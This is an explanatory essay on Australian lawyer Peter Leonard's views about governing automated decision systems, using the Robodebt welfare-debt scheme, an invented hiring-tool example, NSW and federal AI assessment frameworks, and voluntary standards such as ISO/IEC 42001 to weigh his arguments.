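# Peter Leonard on AI governance, assurance and directors' accountability in organisations

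## Who Peter Leonard is and the problem he addresses

Peter Leonard is an Australian lawyer and business consultant who advises companies and governments on data and artificial intelligence (AI). He writes about AI governance, the arrangements an organisation uses to decide who may approve, use, check and stop an AI system. He argues that an AI system is safe only when people with the right skills make informed decisions about it and their organisation can check that they did. He starts from the people who commission a system, switch it on and act on its results, whereas much writing on AI risk starts from the technology, such as biased data or models whose workings nobody can inspect.

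Leonard was a founding partner of the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and led its technology and data practice for 28 years until he retired from the partnership in 2017, according to Terrapinn's conference biography, *Peter Leonard* (2026). He is now principal of Data Synergies, a consultancy that helps organisations with AI and data governance, from the technical design of data systems to legal compliance. Because he sells advice on the subject he writes about, he could benefit if companies accept his argument that they need better governance than they have.

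Profiles of Leonard differ on his other posts, mostly because some are older than others. The Terrapinn biography lists him as an Adjunct Professor of UNSW Law & Justice, at the University of New South Wales, and The Org's directory entry, *Peter Leonard*, gives January 2025 as the start of that post. An older UNSW profile lists him as a part-time Professor of Practice in the Business School, the title he held in 2021. In March 2024 he joined the National Data Advisory Council, which advises the federal data commissioner on data sharing, and the National Data Commissioner's *The National Data Advisory Council* still lists him as a member.

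Leonard has probably left the New South Wales government's AI committee. iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members* listed him among the committee's eleven founding members. In September 2025 the government appointed an independent chair and seven new members to the committee, by then called the AI Review Committee. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* page does not list him, and his 2026 biography does not mention the committee, although the National Data Commissioner, The Org and the marketing association ADMA's profile, *Peter Leonard*, still do.

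### What he wants organisations to govern

Leonard calls the thing that needs governing an "automation application". His December 2020 essay for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Ensuring that responsible humans make good AI*, tied the term to decisions that use AI or machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from data. The fuller version, published by SCL under the same title in 2021, widened it to any product or service that automates decisions, "whether or not deploying 'true' AI or ML". In both versions, an automation application consists of data, algorithms, code and, unusually, people. It therefore includes the clerk who acts on a score and the manager who approved the purchase, so testing only the software leaves part of the application untested.

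A few other terms recur in his work. The developer builds an AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own business, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is a deployer. An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system could harm, how badly, and what would reduce the harm. An organisation does one before using the system and repeats it when the system changes. Assurance means checks that give justified confidence that a system, and the people around it, work as intended. Some risk always remains after these efforts. Leonard calls this residual risk and wants organisations to manage it deliberately.

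### Why automated decisions go wrong

Leonard gave his fullest diagnosis of the problem in an interview for UNSW BusinessThink's *How to avoid the ethical pitfalls of artificial intelligence and machine learning*. He begins with how organisations divide up risk, with one team checking the data, another the model and a third privacy. Each part may pass, but harm arises when the parts run together across a variety of real cases, which nobody has examined. He says established risk frameworks often miss or misdiagnose such harm because the risks are unfamiliar and come from the interaction of people and machines. In the UNSW newsroom's version of the interview, he adds that good technology can produce good outputs which people then use badly.

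Leonard argues that people use automation applications badly because an output can be reliable in one setting and wrong in another, and those who act on it often work outside the technology team and do not know when it is unreliable. In the SCL essay's comparison, everyone knows that a Ferrari is unsuitable for rough country, but the limits of an automation application are much harder to see, and sometimes even its deployer cannot work them out.

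Leonard finds that organisations are often confused about whether data scientists, technology specialists or business executives should identify and manage a given risk. In digital advertising, for example, the marketing chief sets a strategy that depends on advertising technology, a technology team runs that technology, a separate team handles privacy, and the three do not share a vocabulary. Rank also matters, and he cites the royal commission (a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence) into Australian banking, which noted that the people who assessed prudential risk had little power compared with those who ran the profit centres.

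A faulty rule in software harms everyone whose case has the same feature, whereas an official who misreads a file harms one applicant. Leonard observes that small individual payouts then add up to a very large sum. He also thinks a system "works fine in the middle of the Bell curve", on ordinary cases, but fails on vulnerable people and minorities, where it can do the most damage.

These are a practitioner's observations, and the interview includes no survey or count of failures to support them. Its two overseas examples, a lawsuit against IBM and an investigation of an algorithm at Goldman Sachs, were only allegations at the time, so the argument depends mostly on one Australian case.

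### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme through which the Australian government claimed back welfare payments between July 2015 and November 2019. It began as a budget measure. According to The Mandarin's *Robodebt, algorithmic accountability and the law of averages*, the government expected its spending on welfare compliance to produce net savings of A$1.5 billion over four years. A pilot ran for the rest of 2015, and the system went fully online in September 2016.

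Centrelink, the welfare agency, had set each person's payments according to the income they reported each fortnight. The tax office held annual figures, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) explains. The Robodebt scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the person's reports. Lawyers in the later court cases called this "income averaging".

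Suppose a casual worker earns A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. The system therefore flags A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income in each fortnight she spent on the benefit, or A$13,000 in all, and treats her as overpaid. Yet the tax figure, her reports and the division are all correct. Had she earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported it, the same calculation would have shown no discrepancy.

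The department then asked the person to explain the difference. If she did not supply enough information, it decided that she owed the money and could take it from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. Roger Clarke, a privacy consultant, points out in a case study of the scheme that people had to find documents for income they had earned years earlier.

Much of this matches Leonard's diagnosis. The false debts came from combining a correct annual figure with an assumption of steady work and a rule that treated silence as proof, though no single component was broken. His broad definition is also useful here, because dividing a sum by 26 is not AI in any sense. The Bell curve fits less well. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many welfare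 recipients do not earn a constant income. The scheme failed on irregular earners, who were entirely ordinary cases for a welfare agency, and checking a modest sample of files would probably have exposed the fault.

Leonard told UNSW BusinessThink that the algorithm was only part of the problem. The bigger part, he said, was that human decision-makers had not informed themselves of its limitations and relied too much on outputs that were right in many contexts and "quite wrong in others". However, the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) notes that earlier debt checks had also used algorithms but kept human oversight, while Robodebt issued debt notices on data-matching alone. In the typical case, then, no official reviewed the output, and people had relied too much on the system earlier, when they approved a design without that step.

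Leonard's remark about the law was published in two versions. In UNSW BusinessThink, he says that Robodebt "as implemented" was clearly illegal. In the UNSW newsroom version, he says that the "targeting of legitimate recipients" was clearly illegal. The first is closer to what the court declared in 2021, which was that a decision that someone owed a debt was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person probably earned a constant fortnightly income. Such a decision was invalid even if the recipient did turn out to owe something. Leonard's own explanation is slightly different. He says that officials had a legal duty to exercise discretion on all the relevant facts, and that blanket use of the algorithm meant they did not.

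IMD's *How to avoid the ethical pitfalls of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2021), a reprint of the interview, puts the cost of the settlement at A$1.2 billion. UNSW BusinessThink puts it at more than A$1.7 billion, and the UNSW newsroom at A$1.8 billion. These figures come from the interviewers, not from Leonard's quoted words, and none is the amount of the settlement. The court approved a payment of A$112 million, including legal costs. The government also promised to withdraw about A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts that it had asserted against about 433,000 people, and to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected from about 381,000 of them. The two higher figures are close to the value of the withdrawn debts, more than half of which the government had never collected. Leonard's point about scale still holds, since the average debt was only about A$4,100.

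After a royal commission into the scheme uncovered new evidence, the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) set aside the orders for the 2021 settlement and approved a larger agreement on 23 June 2026, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The agreement provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, for the total of A$548.5 million given in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements. The new agreement also covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness because a member of the class action had died. Justice Beach wrote that many documented deaths are connected to a Robodebt claim.

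### Unlawful policy or failed governance?

One can object that this has little to do with AI governance, because ministers and officials adopted an unlawful policy and a computer carried it out quickly. The court record supports the objection. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone, and a clerk who raised the same debts by hand would have had no better basis. Nobody needed a technical audit to discover the problem either. Beach recounts that the government kept the scheme going despite legal advice that averaging was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting it. In his view the position was clear by 2017 at the latest, and the scheme ran for more than two years after that.

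Other accounts combine the two explanations. Clarke blames poor data-matching, faulty inference and inadequate legal foundations, while AIhub calls the method flawed and illegal and adds that the scheme lacked oversight. Automation also extended the scheme's reach, since a department that had to assign a person to every file would have struggled to pursue 433,000 people. The royal commission did not condemn automation itself, and CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the commission's view that automated systems can improve consistency and accuracy "when done well".

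Leonard can accommodate much of the objection, because he called the scheme illegal himself and his definition already includes the people who approve and oversee a system. But if that definition is broad enough to count ignoring one's own lawyers as a failure of AI governance, then the remedy in this case was ordinary respect for legal advice, and Robodebt is only weak evidence that organisations need new frameworks.

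Part of his diagnosis also looks weaker now than it did in 2021. He described decision-makers who had failed to inform themselves, and Justice Murphy took a similar view that year, finding little evidence that officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful and preferring to assume a "stuff-up". Five years later, the official summary of Justice Beach's judgment refers to knowledge of the unlawfulness or reckless indifference to it. The new settlement pays for a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that involves the deliberate or reckless misuse of official power. Justice Beach approved the settlement without trying that claim, so his judgment does not establish what any particular official knew. But if some officials did know, better information would not have stopped them. Halting the scheme required somebody with the power to do so and a reason to use it. Leonard is aware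 of this problem. The SCL essay warns that words stop mattering when incentives outweigh social responsibility, and that an organisation's accountability is often unreal until specified individuals carry it. Even so, his account explains how Robodebt was built better than it explains why it lasted until November 2019. The New South Wales committee that he helped to found would not have solved the problem either, since it only advises and agencies keep the final decision.

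In the UNSW version of the interview, Leonard raised a further difficulty in applying the Robodebt case to companies. A government agency that acts on a poor inference can breach administrative law directly. Businesses face narrower constraints, chiefly anti-discrimination and consumer law, and he thought this was why Robodebt had not caused the same urgency among them. A company can therefore run a badly designed automated process for years without breaking any law, and perhaps nobody will look for the people it harms unless the company's own staff do.

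## Impact assessment and assurance of AI systems

Leonard wants organisations to look for such harm themselves, before they switch a system on and again while it runs. He borrows from two methods that businesses already know, privacy impact assessment and environmental impact assessment, and uses each to make a different point.

### Two existing models

A right to privacy is vague, so reasonable people can disagree about whether a shop breaches it by tracking customers' phones. In a privacy impact assessment, lawyers, privacy officers and other trained people assess whether a particular practice could harm the people whose information it uses, and recommend changes. Leonard told UNSW BusinessThink that organisations can protect "a pretty amorphous concept" in this way, and that they have become quite good at it. He had written *Privacy Harms* (2020) for the national privacy regulator.

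Legislators cannot list every unsafe use of an automation application in advance. They had the same problem with large building projects, which can affect air, water, noise, wildlife, views and traffic, so they made developers study these environmental effects and publish the results. In the SCL essay, Leonard notes that nobody expects the developer of an industrial estate merely to comply with a statement of ethical principles. He argues that the law could likewise require people to identify and reduce the reasonably foreseeable risks of automation and to manage the risks that remain.

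The analogy is weaker for harms that nobody foresees. In evidence to Canadian parliamentarians published on openparliament.ca, one speaker accepted that algorithmic impact assessments draw on environmental ones, but feared that many of AI's harms are unforeseeable. Leonard concedes that automation brings harms that are "not readily foreseen". A company can also quickly put software to a new use, whereas a quarry stays in one place. A single study before launch is therefore less useful for software than for a quarry.

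### The steps, with an invented example

Leonard describes the parts of an assessment across his essay and interviews. In an invented example, a retail chain buys a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool scores 1,000 applications a year, and the chain plans to interview the 100 highest scorers.

The chain first defines the context of use and the likely users, because safety depends partly on the users' skill. Leonard gives the example of a scalpel, which needs no added safety features in the hands of a skilled surgeon. The vendor built the chain's tool from the records of office workers, but the chain is hiring shop assistants. The users are store managers who hire twice a year and do not know what a score of 71 means. In *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, guidance from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) would have the chain ask even earlier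 whether it should use AI here at all. The answer might be no, since a person spending five minutes on each application could read all 1,000 in about 83 hours.

If the chain goes ahead, it works out who could be harmed and how badly. Some applicants could be turned down for a job because of their sex, age or disability, or because of time off to care for someone. The Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* mentions recruitment algorithms that favoured men over women. The chain could also face a discrimination claim and miss out on good staff.

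Leonard thinks one person rarely has the knowledge to spot all this. On UNSW Business School's podcast *The Business of AI* (Episode 3), he said he wanted lawyers, ethicists, data scientists and AI experts involved. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) go further and recommend consulting the communities that a system could affect, because a single organisation is extremely unlikely to know enough about the possible harms. The chain might ask a carers' association, which would probably raise career breaks at once.

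So the chain runs the tool on last year's applications without acting on the scores. Of the 1,000 applicants, 200 had been out of work for a year or more, and the tool puts only five of them in its top 100. Recruiters who read the same 200 applications without seeing the scores would have interviewed 18, so the tool missed at least 13 people they wanted. A check on data quality would not have exposed this, because every date in the files is correct. More generally, Leonard observes in the essay that data-quality work mostly covers whether people can find and load the data, and neglects whether the data suits the decision.

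The chain then mitigates the risk by getting the vendor to remove career breaks from the score, restricting the tool to shop jobs, and plainly warning store managers about what they cannot learn from the score. In a second trial, 14 of the 200 reach the top 100, so the tool still misses at least four of the recruiters' 18, which is part of the residual risk. A named manager, who must have the power to switch the tool off, now has to decide whether the chain can accept that risk and write down why.

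After launch, the chain repeats the comparison every quarter, lets rejected applicants ask for a human review, and sets in advance the result at which the manager must stop using the tool. Leonard says many organisations lack the feedback mechanisms to find and fix unfair results promptly. The chain also has to monitor its own staff, because if store managers habitually interview only the top ten, the trials of the top 100 no longer reflect what happens to applicants. This is why Leonard, in the UNSW newsroom interview (2021), wanted organisations to review the "end-to-end decision-making process" and not only the AI. If the vendor updates the model, or the chain wants to use it for promotions, the chain starts the assessment again.

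The law firm Allens expects impact assessments to also help organisations decide whether new Australian privacy rules require their privacy policies to cover automated decisions.

### Tools without a fixed purpose

The chain can test its ranking tool because the tool does one job. In *GenAI before the courts*, an article from about the end of 2023 on lawyers' use of generative AI, Leonard explains why this approach does not work for chatbots. Most earlier AI in law firms had a particular application, for which both the vendor and the firm tested it, and specially trained staff used it. With a general-purpose chatbot, each user chooses the task while typing, and the organisation may never have evaluated the chatbot for that task.

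Leonard gives three other reasons why generative AI is different. It sometimes makes highly convincing mistakes, at unpredictable times. People can disclose confidential information in their prompts. And a public model carries different risks from a closed one that an organisation has evaluated and controls. On the podcast he gave the example of a hospital doctor who uses ChatGPT to summarise patient notes for a discharge summary. The doctor will probably read the draft carefully, so a mistake in it may do no harm, but the patient's record has already left the hospital.

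The article contrasts two uses of ChatGPT in court work. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, asked it to summarise an area of law he knew well, checked the text, and took full personal responsibility for the judgment in which he used it. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, filed a brief in which at least six of the cited cases appeared to be bogus. The judge in that case ordered him and his firm to pay US$5,000. Leonard points out that the judge penalised the lawyers for what they did after the tool's error, which was to file the brief unchecked and then stand by it.

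Leonard advises law firms not to ban generative AI. He says they should set up governance and review processes, be careful about what staff enter into public tools, spend time and money on training, and have suitably skilled lawyers verify outputs before anyone relies on them. This moves much of the work from testing a tool before purchase to checking its outputs when they are used, and the quality of those checks depends on the person doing them. Leonard describes a woman who cited nine fictitious cases to an English tax tribunal and did not know that she could look them up in free databases.

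He expected the problem to decline as the tools improved and people got used to them. Better tools make fewer mistakes, but a lawyer who has checked fifty citations and found them all correct may not check the next one. The hypothetical retail chain faces the same risk. A store manager who pastes applications into a public chatbot and asks for the best five has bypassed the assessment, and the chain may never find out.

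### Who must assess, and when

The SCL essay does not settle the threshold at which the law should require an assessment, or how to divide the work among the developer, the deployer and the user. Leonard calls these "important matters of detail" but does not accept that they make the task too hard.

These points matter because a low threshold would require a small firm to assess its spam filter, while under a high one the ranking tool may go unassessed. Leonard wants methods simple enough for a start-up to apply, and he told UNSW BusinessThink that the field should not become the preserve of large risk consultancies.

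Dividing the work is difficult because each party knows something the others do not. In the example, the vendor knows what data went into the tool, the chain knows the jobs and the applicants, and the store managers know how they really use the scores. The vendor could supply its test results and the tool's known limits, the chain could test the tool on its own applicants, and the managers could report odd rankings. Leonard does not propose a division in the essay, so this one is only an illustration.

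The New South Wales government has answered the threshold question for its own agencies. Under the Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024) page, since updated for a redesign launched in January 2026, agencies must assess every use of AI, including systems they buy. They complete a workbook in four parts:

1. Officials confirm that they have the right expertise, describe the use, and name a responsible officer.
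2. They answer 16 questions. The workbook calculates a risk level from the answers and lists the follow-up the agency must complete, such as a privacy impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment or a cybersecurity review.
3. They can work through further questions to find more risks and matching controls. This part is optional but recommended.
4. They record who signed off and file the result. If the risk is high or critical, they also enter the system in the agency's AI register and refer it to the AI Review Committee.

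Agencies repeat the assessment whenever the features, data, purpose or decision context changes. The 16 questions include how autonomously the system acts, what data it uses and what kind of decision it influences. An official interviewed by Digital NSW said that the initial assessment takes 15 minutes, whereas the old version could take more than 40 hours. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services, which counts as high risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. It therefore needs privacy, cybersecurity and legal reviews and goes to the committee.

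The threshold for referral has changed. The NSW Department of Customer Service told parliament in *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024) that agencies had to refer a system if its risk was still mid-range or higher after mitigation. Australian Government Architecture, a federal website, describes another version in which the remaining risk had to be high. Officials could therefore avoid outside review by overrating their own safeguards. The initial rating now reflects the system's characteristics before mitigation, which prevents this but probably sends some well-controlled systems to the committee.

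Leonard, then a member of the committee, said on the podcast that it reviewed basically all the state government's uses of AI and automated decision-making, though the department's answer to parliament describes a narrower role. He has called the earlier framework "an excellent example", but warned that its designers did not have generative AI in mind. The redesigned framework covers newer systems, including AI agents. *Building trust in government AI*, published by the national science agency CSIRO, credits the redesign to a New South Wales government team working with CSIRO's Data61 and does not mention Leonard.

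The federal government has taken a similar approach. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* (2025) also has officials assess inherent risk before they reach a threshold decision. In June 2026, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a federal AI review committee. Both schemes are for government bodies, so neither would apply to the invented retail chain.

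### Trade secrets

Leonard concedes in the SCL essay that outsiders will often be unable to see how an automation application works. Many analytical methods have legal protection only while they stay secret, and people who learn how an algorithm works may game it. He regards this secrecy as a bigger obstacle to developing good industry practice than the "black box" problem of models that nobody can explain.

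Secrecy also limits assurance, though not completely. The retail chain found the problem with career breaks by comparing the tool's rankings with its recruiters' choices, which required no access to the code. But it could not see what else the tool had learned from the vendor's data, and an unannounced update would make the chain's trials out of date. A large customer can bargain for notice of updates and a confidential audit, but a small one often cannot, and a rejected applicant has no contract with the vendor. Disclosure would not solve everything, because the rules that a machine learns from data may be unreadable even to an auditor who has them, as Caetano and colleagues point out.

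This is in some tension with Leonard's environmental analogy, because the laws he draws on require developers to publish their assessments as well as carry them out. A company could publish a tool's purpose, the groups it tested and the error rates without revealing the formula, but few seem to do so. *Measuring Justice*, from the American research institute Data & Society, notes that few completed algorithmic impact assessments are public. This makes it hard to study whether they work.

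### Form-filling

Leonard reports that some executives already see governance as form over substance. He wants it to be more than "a tick-the-box compliance checklist", but he also defends checklists. He cites the surgeon Atul Gawande's argument that a simple checklist in the right hands can improve the results of surgery. Leonard thinks a checklist's value depends on who fills it in and whether somebody checks that they thought about it.

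The people who fill in an impact assessment often have reasons to find little risk. Caetano and colleagues learned from risk and compliance practitioners that organisations tend to underestimate risk, or at least under-report it, when the assessment leaves room for discretion. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a comparison of impact assessments in several fields, warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical measures because people who are harmed may then be unable to contest it.

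The New South Wales redesign deals with part of this. Apolitical, a network for public servants, says in a case study that agencies cannot answer the questions and then decide for themselves that they need do nothing more. CSIRO's researchers also asked about the conditions that create risk and avoided questions like "Have you used X safeguard?", which encourage box-ticking. But officials still choose the answers, and an official in a hurry can describe a system as less autonomous than it is. Agencies might never apply the new questions to some older systems, since iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that they need not reassess existing systems unless those systems have changed greatly.

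There is little evidence that assessments reduce harm. CSIRO reports that the team tested the new scoring logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases, including 20 reference cases with known risk levels, and that it consistently identified the high-risk ones. The test is useful for checking how the workbook sorts accurately described cases, but it cannot show whether officials describe their systems accurately or whether fewer people come to harm.

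Leonard's view of how well assessments work may have changed since 2021. His profile at the International Association of Privacy Professionals lists a 2025 conference talk on privacy impact assessments, subtitled "The Good, the Bad and the Ugly", and another in Sydney that May on automated decision-making. The profile gives only the talks' titles, which are not enough to attribute a newer opinion to him.

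The review committee produced the most encouraging result. According to Brookes, in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*, it approved a dozen high-value or high-risk projects in its first year, and all of them needed changes first. Some of the changes may have been minor, and nobody has compared these projects with similar ones that skipped review. Still, the agencies had already assessed the projects themselves, and outside reviewers found something to fix each time. A private company has no such committee, so the retail chain would have to find its own outside reviewer.

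## What voluntary standards can do

A company without a review committee can still turn to published guidance. In 2019, Karen Andrews, then Australia's industry minister, announced voluntary AI ethics principles covering matters such as fairness and accountability. More than 18 months later, Leonard told UNSW BusinessThink that he looked at them and asked, "What good is that?" He compared them to the ten commandments, which he said were great to have, and wanted to know whether people would follow the principles and what would happen if they did not.

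Leonard does not object to the content of such statements, but he complains that executives happily promote them and then fail to apply them across a whole decision system. In the invented example of the retail chain, nobody could have learned from a commitment to fairness that they needed to compare the ranking tool's top 100 with the recruiters' choices. He thinks principles are worth publishing only if somebody also does the harder work of creating assurance and governance methods, and if the organisation's incentives favour good practice.

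### Methods first, penalties second

Leonard accepts that some regulation is necessary to create those incentives, but he thinks organisations should know how to get good outcomes before the law punishes them for bad ones. Then "you come behind with a big stick" if they do not use the tools or use them badly. He believes that neither rewards nor penalties ever work on their own.

A penalty for not using the tools could apply to a chain that had never tested its software, even if nobody had yet traced any harm to it. Most penalties that companies face now work differently. Anti-discrimination law can punish the chain if its software turns women away because of their sex, but usually only after a rejected applicant has worked out what happened and complained.

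Whether methods should come before penalties is open to dispute. Methods for a new technology are never finished, so an industry that dislikes regulation can always argue that they are not ready, and Leonard gives no test in the interview for when they would be. The threat of a penalty can also persuade companies to pay for methods they would otherwise put off. Still, it would be hard to justify fining a company for skipping a check that nobody yet knew how to do.

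Leonard worries most about small companies, which he calls "the really dangerous ones, generally". Large organisations often reach a reasonably good decision, if clumsily. A small one may have no checks and balances, because nobody requires them, and it can grow fast enough to do great damage in a short time. The tools therefore have to be simple enough that a business in a hurry will use them before it causes serious harm.

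### The ten guardrails and the six practices

Leonard does not appear to have published an opinion on Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard or on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A February 2025 Mediaweek article on not waiting for AI regulation is by Rob Nicholls, not Leonard. But both standards can be judged by criteria from Leonard's 2021 remarks: whether they contain usable methods, whether a small firm could apply them, and whether ignoring them has consequences.

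The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) sets out ten guardrails for organisations that build or use AI. Its first version focuses on deployers, who make up most of the Australian businesses involved and had the greatest need for guidance, according to feedback the department received. In October 2025 the department's National AI Centre published the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which recast the guardrails as six practices.

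| Function | Guardrails of 2024 | Closest practice of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1. An accountability process, with an overall owner, an AI strategy and training | Decide who is accountable |
| Risk | 2. A risk management process that continues after launch | Measure and manage risks |
| The system and its data | 3. Data governance and security; 4. Testing before launch and monitoring afterwards | Test and monitor |
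| Human control | 5. Ways for people to intervene | Maintain human control |
| People affected | 7. Ways to challenge a decision; 10. Engagement with stakeholders | Understand impacts and plan accordingly |
| Information | 6. Telling users about AI; 8. Sharing information along the supply chain; 9. Keeping records | Share essential information |

The guardrails go well beyond the 2019 principles. The fourth guardrail, for example, requires an organisation to test a system against clearly defined acceptance criteria. The retail chain might have decided that its tool could miss no more than two of the 18 long-term unemployed applicants whom the recruiters wanted to interview. The tool still missed at least four after the vendor's changes, so it would have failed, and the chain would have had to keep it switched off or openly relax the criterion. Under the Standard, however, the chain chooses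 the limit, and if it was keen to use the tool it could have started with a limit of five.

The Standard also partly addresses how to divide the work between developer and deployer, a question Leonard's SCL essay left open. Under the eighth guardrail, organisations tell one another how they built a system and what data and models it contains. Procurement guidance helps deployers write these expectations into supplier contracts.

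The Standard does less well on simplicity. It runs to nearly 60 pages, including worked examples on a chatbot, facial recognition, a recommender engine and the detection of warehouse accidents, which is a lot for the founder of a six-person company to read. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *The 10 guardrails*, describes the 2025 guidance as updated and simplified. The guidance comes in a short version for organisations that are just starting and a longer one for specialists, which is close to what Leonard asked for. But a busy firm could read "test and monitor" in the short version, try the tool on a few cases and assume it has done enough.

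Neither document provides a means of enforcement. The Standard often uses the word "must", but it is voluntary and does not provide for outside checks. The government had proposed parallel mandatory guardrails, the tenth of which would have required conformity assessments, or formal checks that an organisation complies. The tenth voluntary guardrail covered stakeholder engagement instead, and the department suggested record keeping and testing as preparation for the assessments.

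### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. It sets requirements for policies, roles and reviews, and an organisation can have an outside party check whether it meets them. According to the consultancy EY, the standard has ten clauses and four annexes.

An organisation first decides which parts of its business and which AI activities the system will cover. Senior management then adopts an AI policy and assigns roles. Staff assess the risks and decide how to treat them. They separately assess how AI systems could affect people, a step that iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists under planning. To treat the risks, they choose controls, such as rules on data quality or human oversight, and compare these with a reference list in the first annex. They must record which controls they apply and justify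 leaving out the others. Once the arrangements are running, internal auditors check whether staff follow them, senior management reviews the results, and the organisation corrects what has gone wrong.

An organisation can then pay an external body to certify that it conforms to the standard. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, advises choosing a certifier registered with the national accreditation body. The certifier's auditors read the documents, interview staff and examine a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

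A certificate is therefore evidence that an independent auditor found working arrangements for managing AI in the organisation, within the stated scope, at the time of the audit. It is worth more than a company's own assurance, but it is weak evidence about any particular system, because the standard sets what IAPP calls high-level requirements and does not fix an acceptable error rate. The vendor of the ranking tool could hold a valid certificate while the tool marked down people who had taken time off to care for someone. The certificate might not even cover the ranking tool if the vendor had limited the scope to another product. A careful buyer would ask for the scope statement and the list of excluded controls, and would still test the tool on its own applicants.

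By Leonard's criteria, ISO/IEC 42001 is strong on process but weaker on simplicity. It shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse much of the work. Such companies tend to be large or to sell to large customers. A start-up has no such work to reuse and may need to hire a consultant.

### What organisations do in practice

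Companies often overestimate how responsibly they use AI. In the Responsible AI Index of 2024, a survey for the National AI Centre, 78 per cent of Australian businesses believed they used AI safely and responsibly, but only 29 per cent had practices to match. The figures date from the time of the Standard's release, so they cannot show whether it made a difference.

A later survey, the Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025), had 344 respondents. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation used AI, yet almost half had received no training in it. Sixty-four per cent said their organisation had not offered an AI training programme, and the reported share not planning one in the next 12 months was 45 per cent. Since the Standard's first guardrail includes training, many organisations evidently fell short of it. Unlike the 2024 index, the survey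 did not compare people's claims with their practices, so it does not show whether that gap has narrowed. Its respondents may also care more about governance than most managers do, in which case the true position is worse.

The institute warns that AI can enter a company unnoticed through an update to software it already uses. It recommends an audit of all operational software. Without one, an organisation may not know about every AI system for which it needs to name an owner.

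The survey report also includes a case study of the Commonwealth Bank, which has more than 2,000 machine-learning models. The bank starts from principles, applies them through its existing risk frameworks, and gives staff a toolkit for developing and monitoring models. This is the bank's own account, but it fits Leonard's view that organisations need methods for putting principles into practice.

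Few small companies could copy the bank. The institute argues that nobody can expect them to give the same governance assurances as large corporations, and it suggests that the government might regulate the design of AI products sold in Australia. That would move part of the burden from the small deployer to the developer. Leonard's remedy of simpler tools leaves more of it with the small firm, which may be least able to carry it. The two approaches are compatible, but design rules are not enough on their own, because a well-designed product can still be wrong for a particular job.

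### How a voluntary standard acquires legal weight

A voluntary standard becomes binding on a company that promises in a contract to follow it. Mishcon de Reya's *Introducing the new artificial intelligence management system standard* (2024) notes that technology suppliers are used to customers asking for ISO/IEC 27001 certification, and the law firm expected similar requests for the AI standard. If the retail chain's contract requires its vendor to stay certified and the vendor lets the certificate lapse, the chain can enforce the promise. A vendor that falsely advertises its compliance also risks a claim for misleading conduct under consumer law.

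Regulators' guidance works less directly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources states in *The legal landscape for AI in Australia* that the Standard is not intended to create new legal obligations and is meant to help organisations comply with existing law and emerging regulatory guidance. A regulator cannot fine a company merely for ignoring guidance. But when a regulator publishes its reading of a statute, companies learn how it is likely to enforce that statute, and they take a known risk if they ignore the guidance.

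Courts could also draw on a standard when they decide whether a company took the care a reasonable organisation would have taken against a foreseeable risk. A published standard is useful evidence that the industry knew of the risk and had a practicable way to reduce it, so a chain that never tested its tool would struggle to argue that nobody tests such tools. Compliance would help the chain's defence but not guarantee success, since a court can find that common practice was not good enough. Similar reasoning may apply to a director's duty of care and diligence under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act. It is still uncertain how much weight Australian judges will give these particular standards.

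### The law in December 2026

In 2024 the department gave another reason to follow the Standard, which was that it set expectations for future legislation. When the government launched the Standard that September, ministers also released a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, with consultation open until 4 October (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). According to Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*, the paper proposed a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails and several ways to enforce them. Enforceable guardrails would have been much like the stick Leonard had described, arriving together with the methods.

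The government did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 builds on existing laws instead, as IAPP reported in *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. Under the plan, existing regulators remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, and a new AI Safety Institute tests the technology and advises them, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *Keep Australians safe*.

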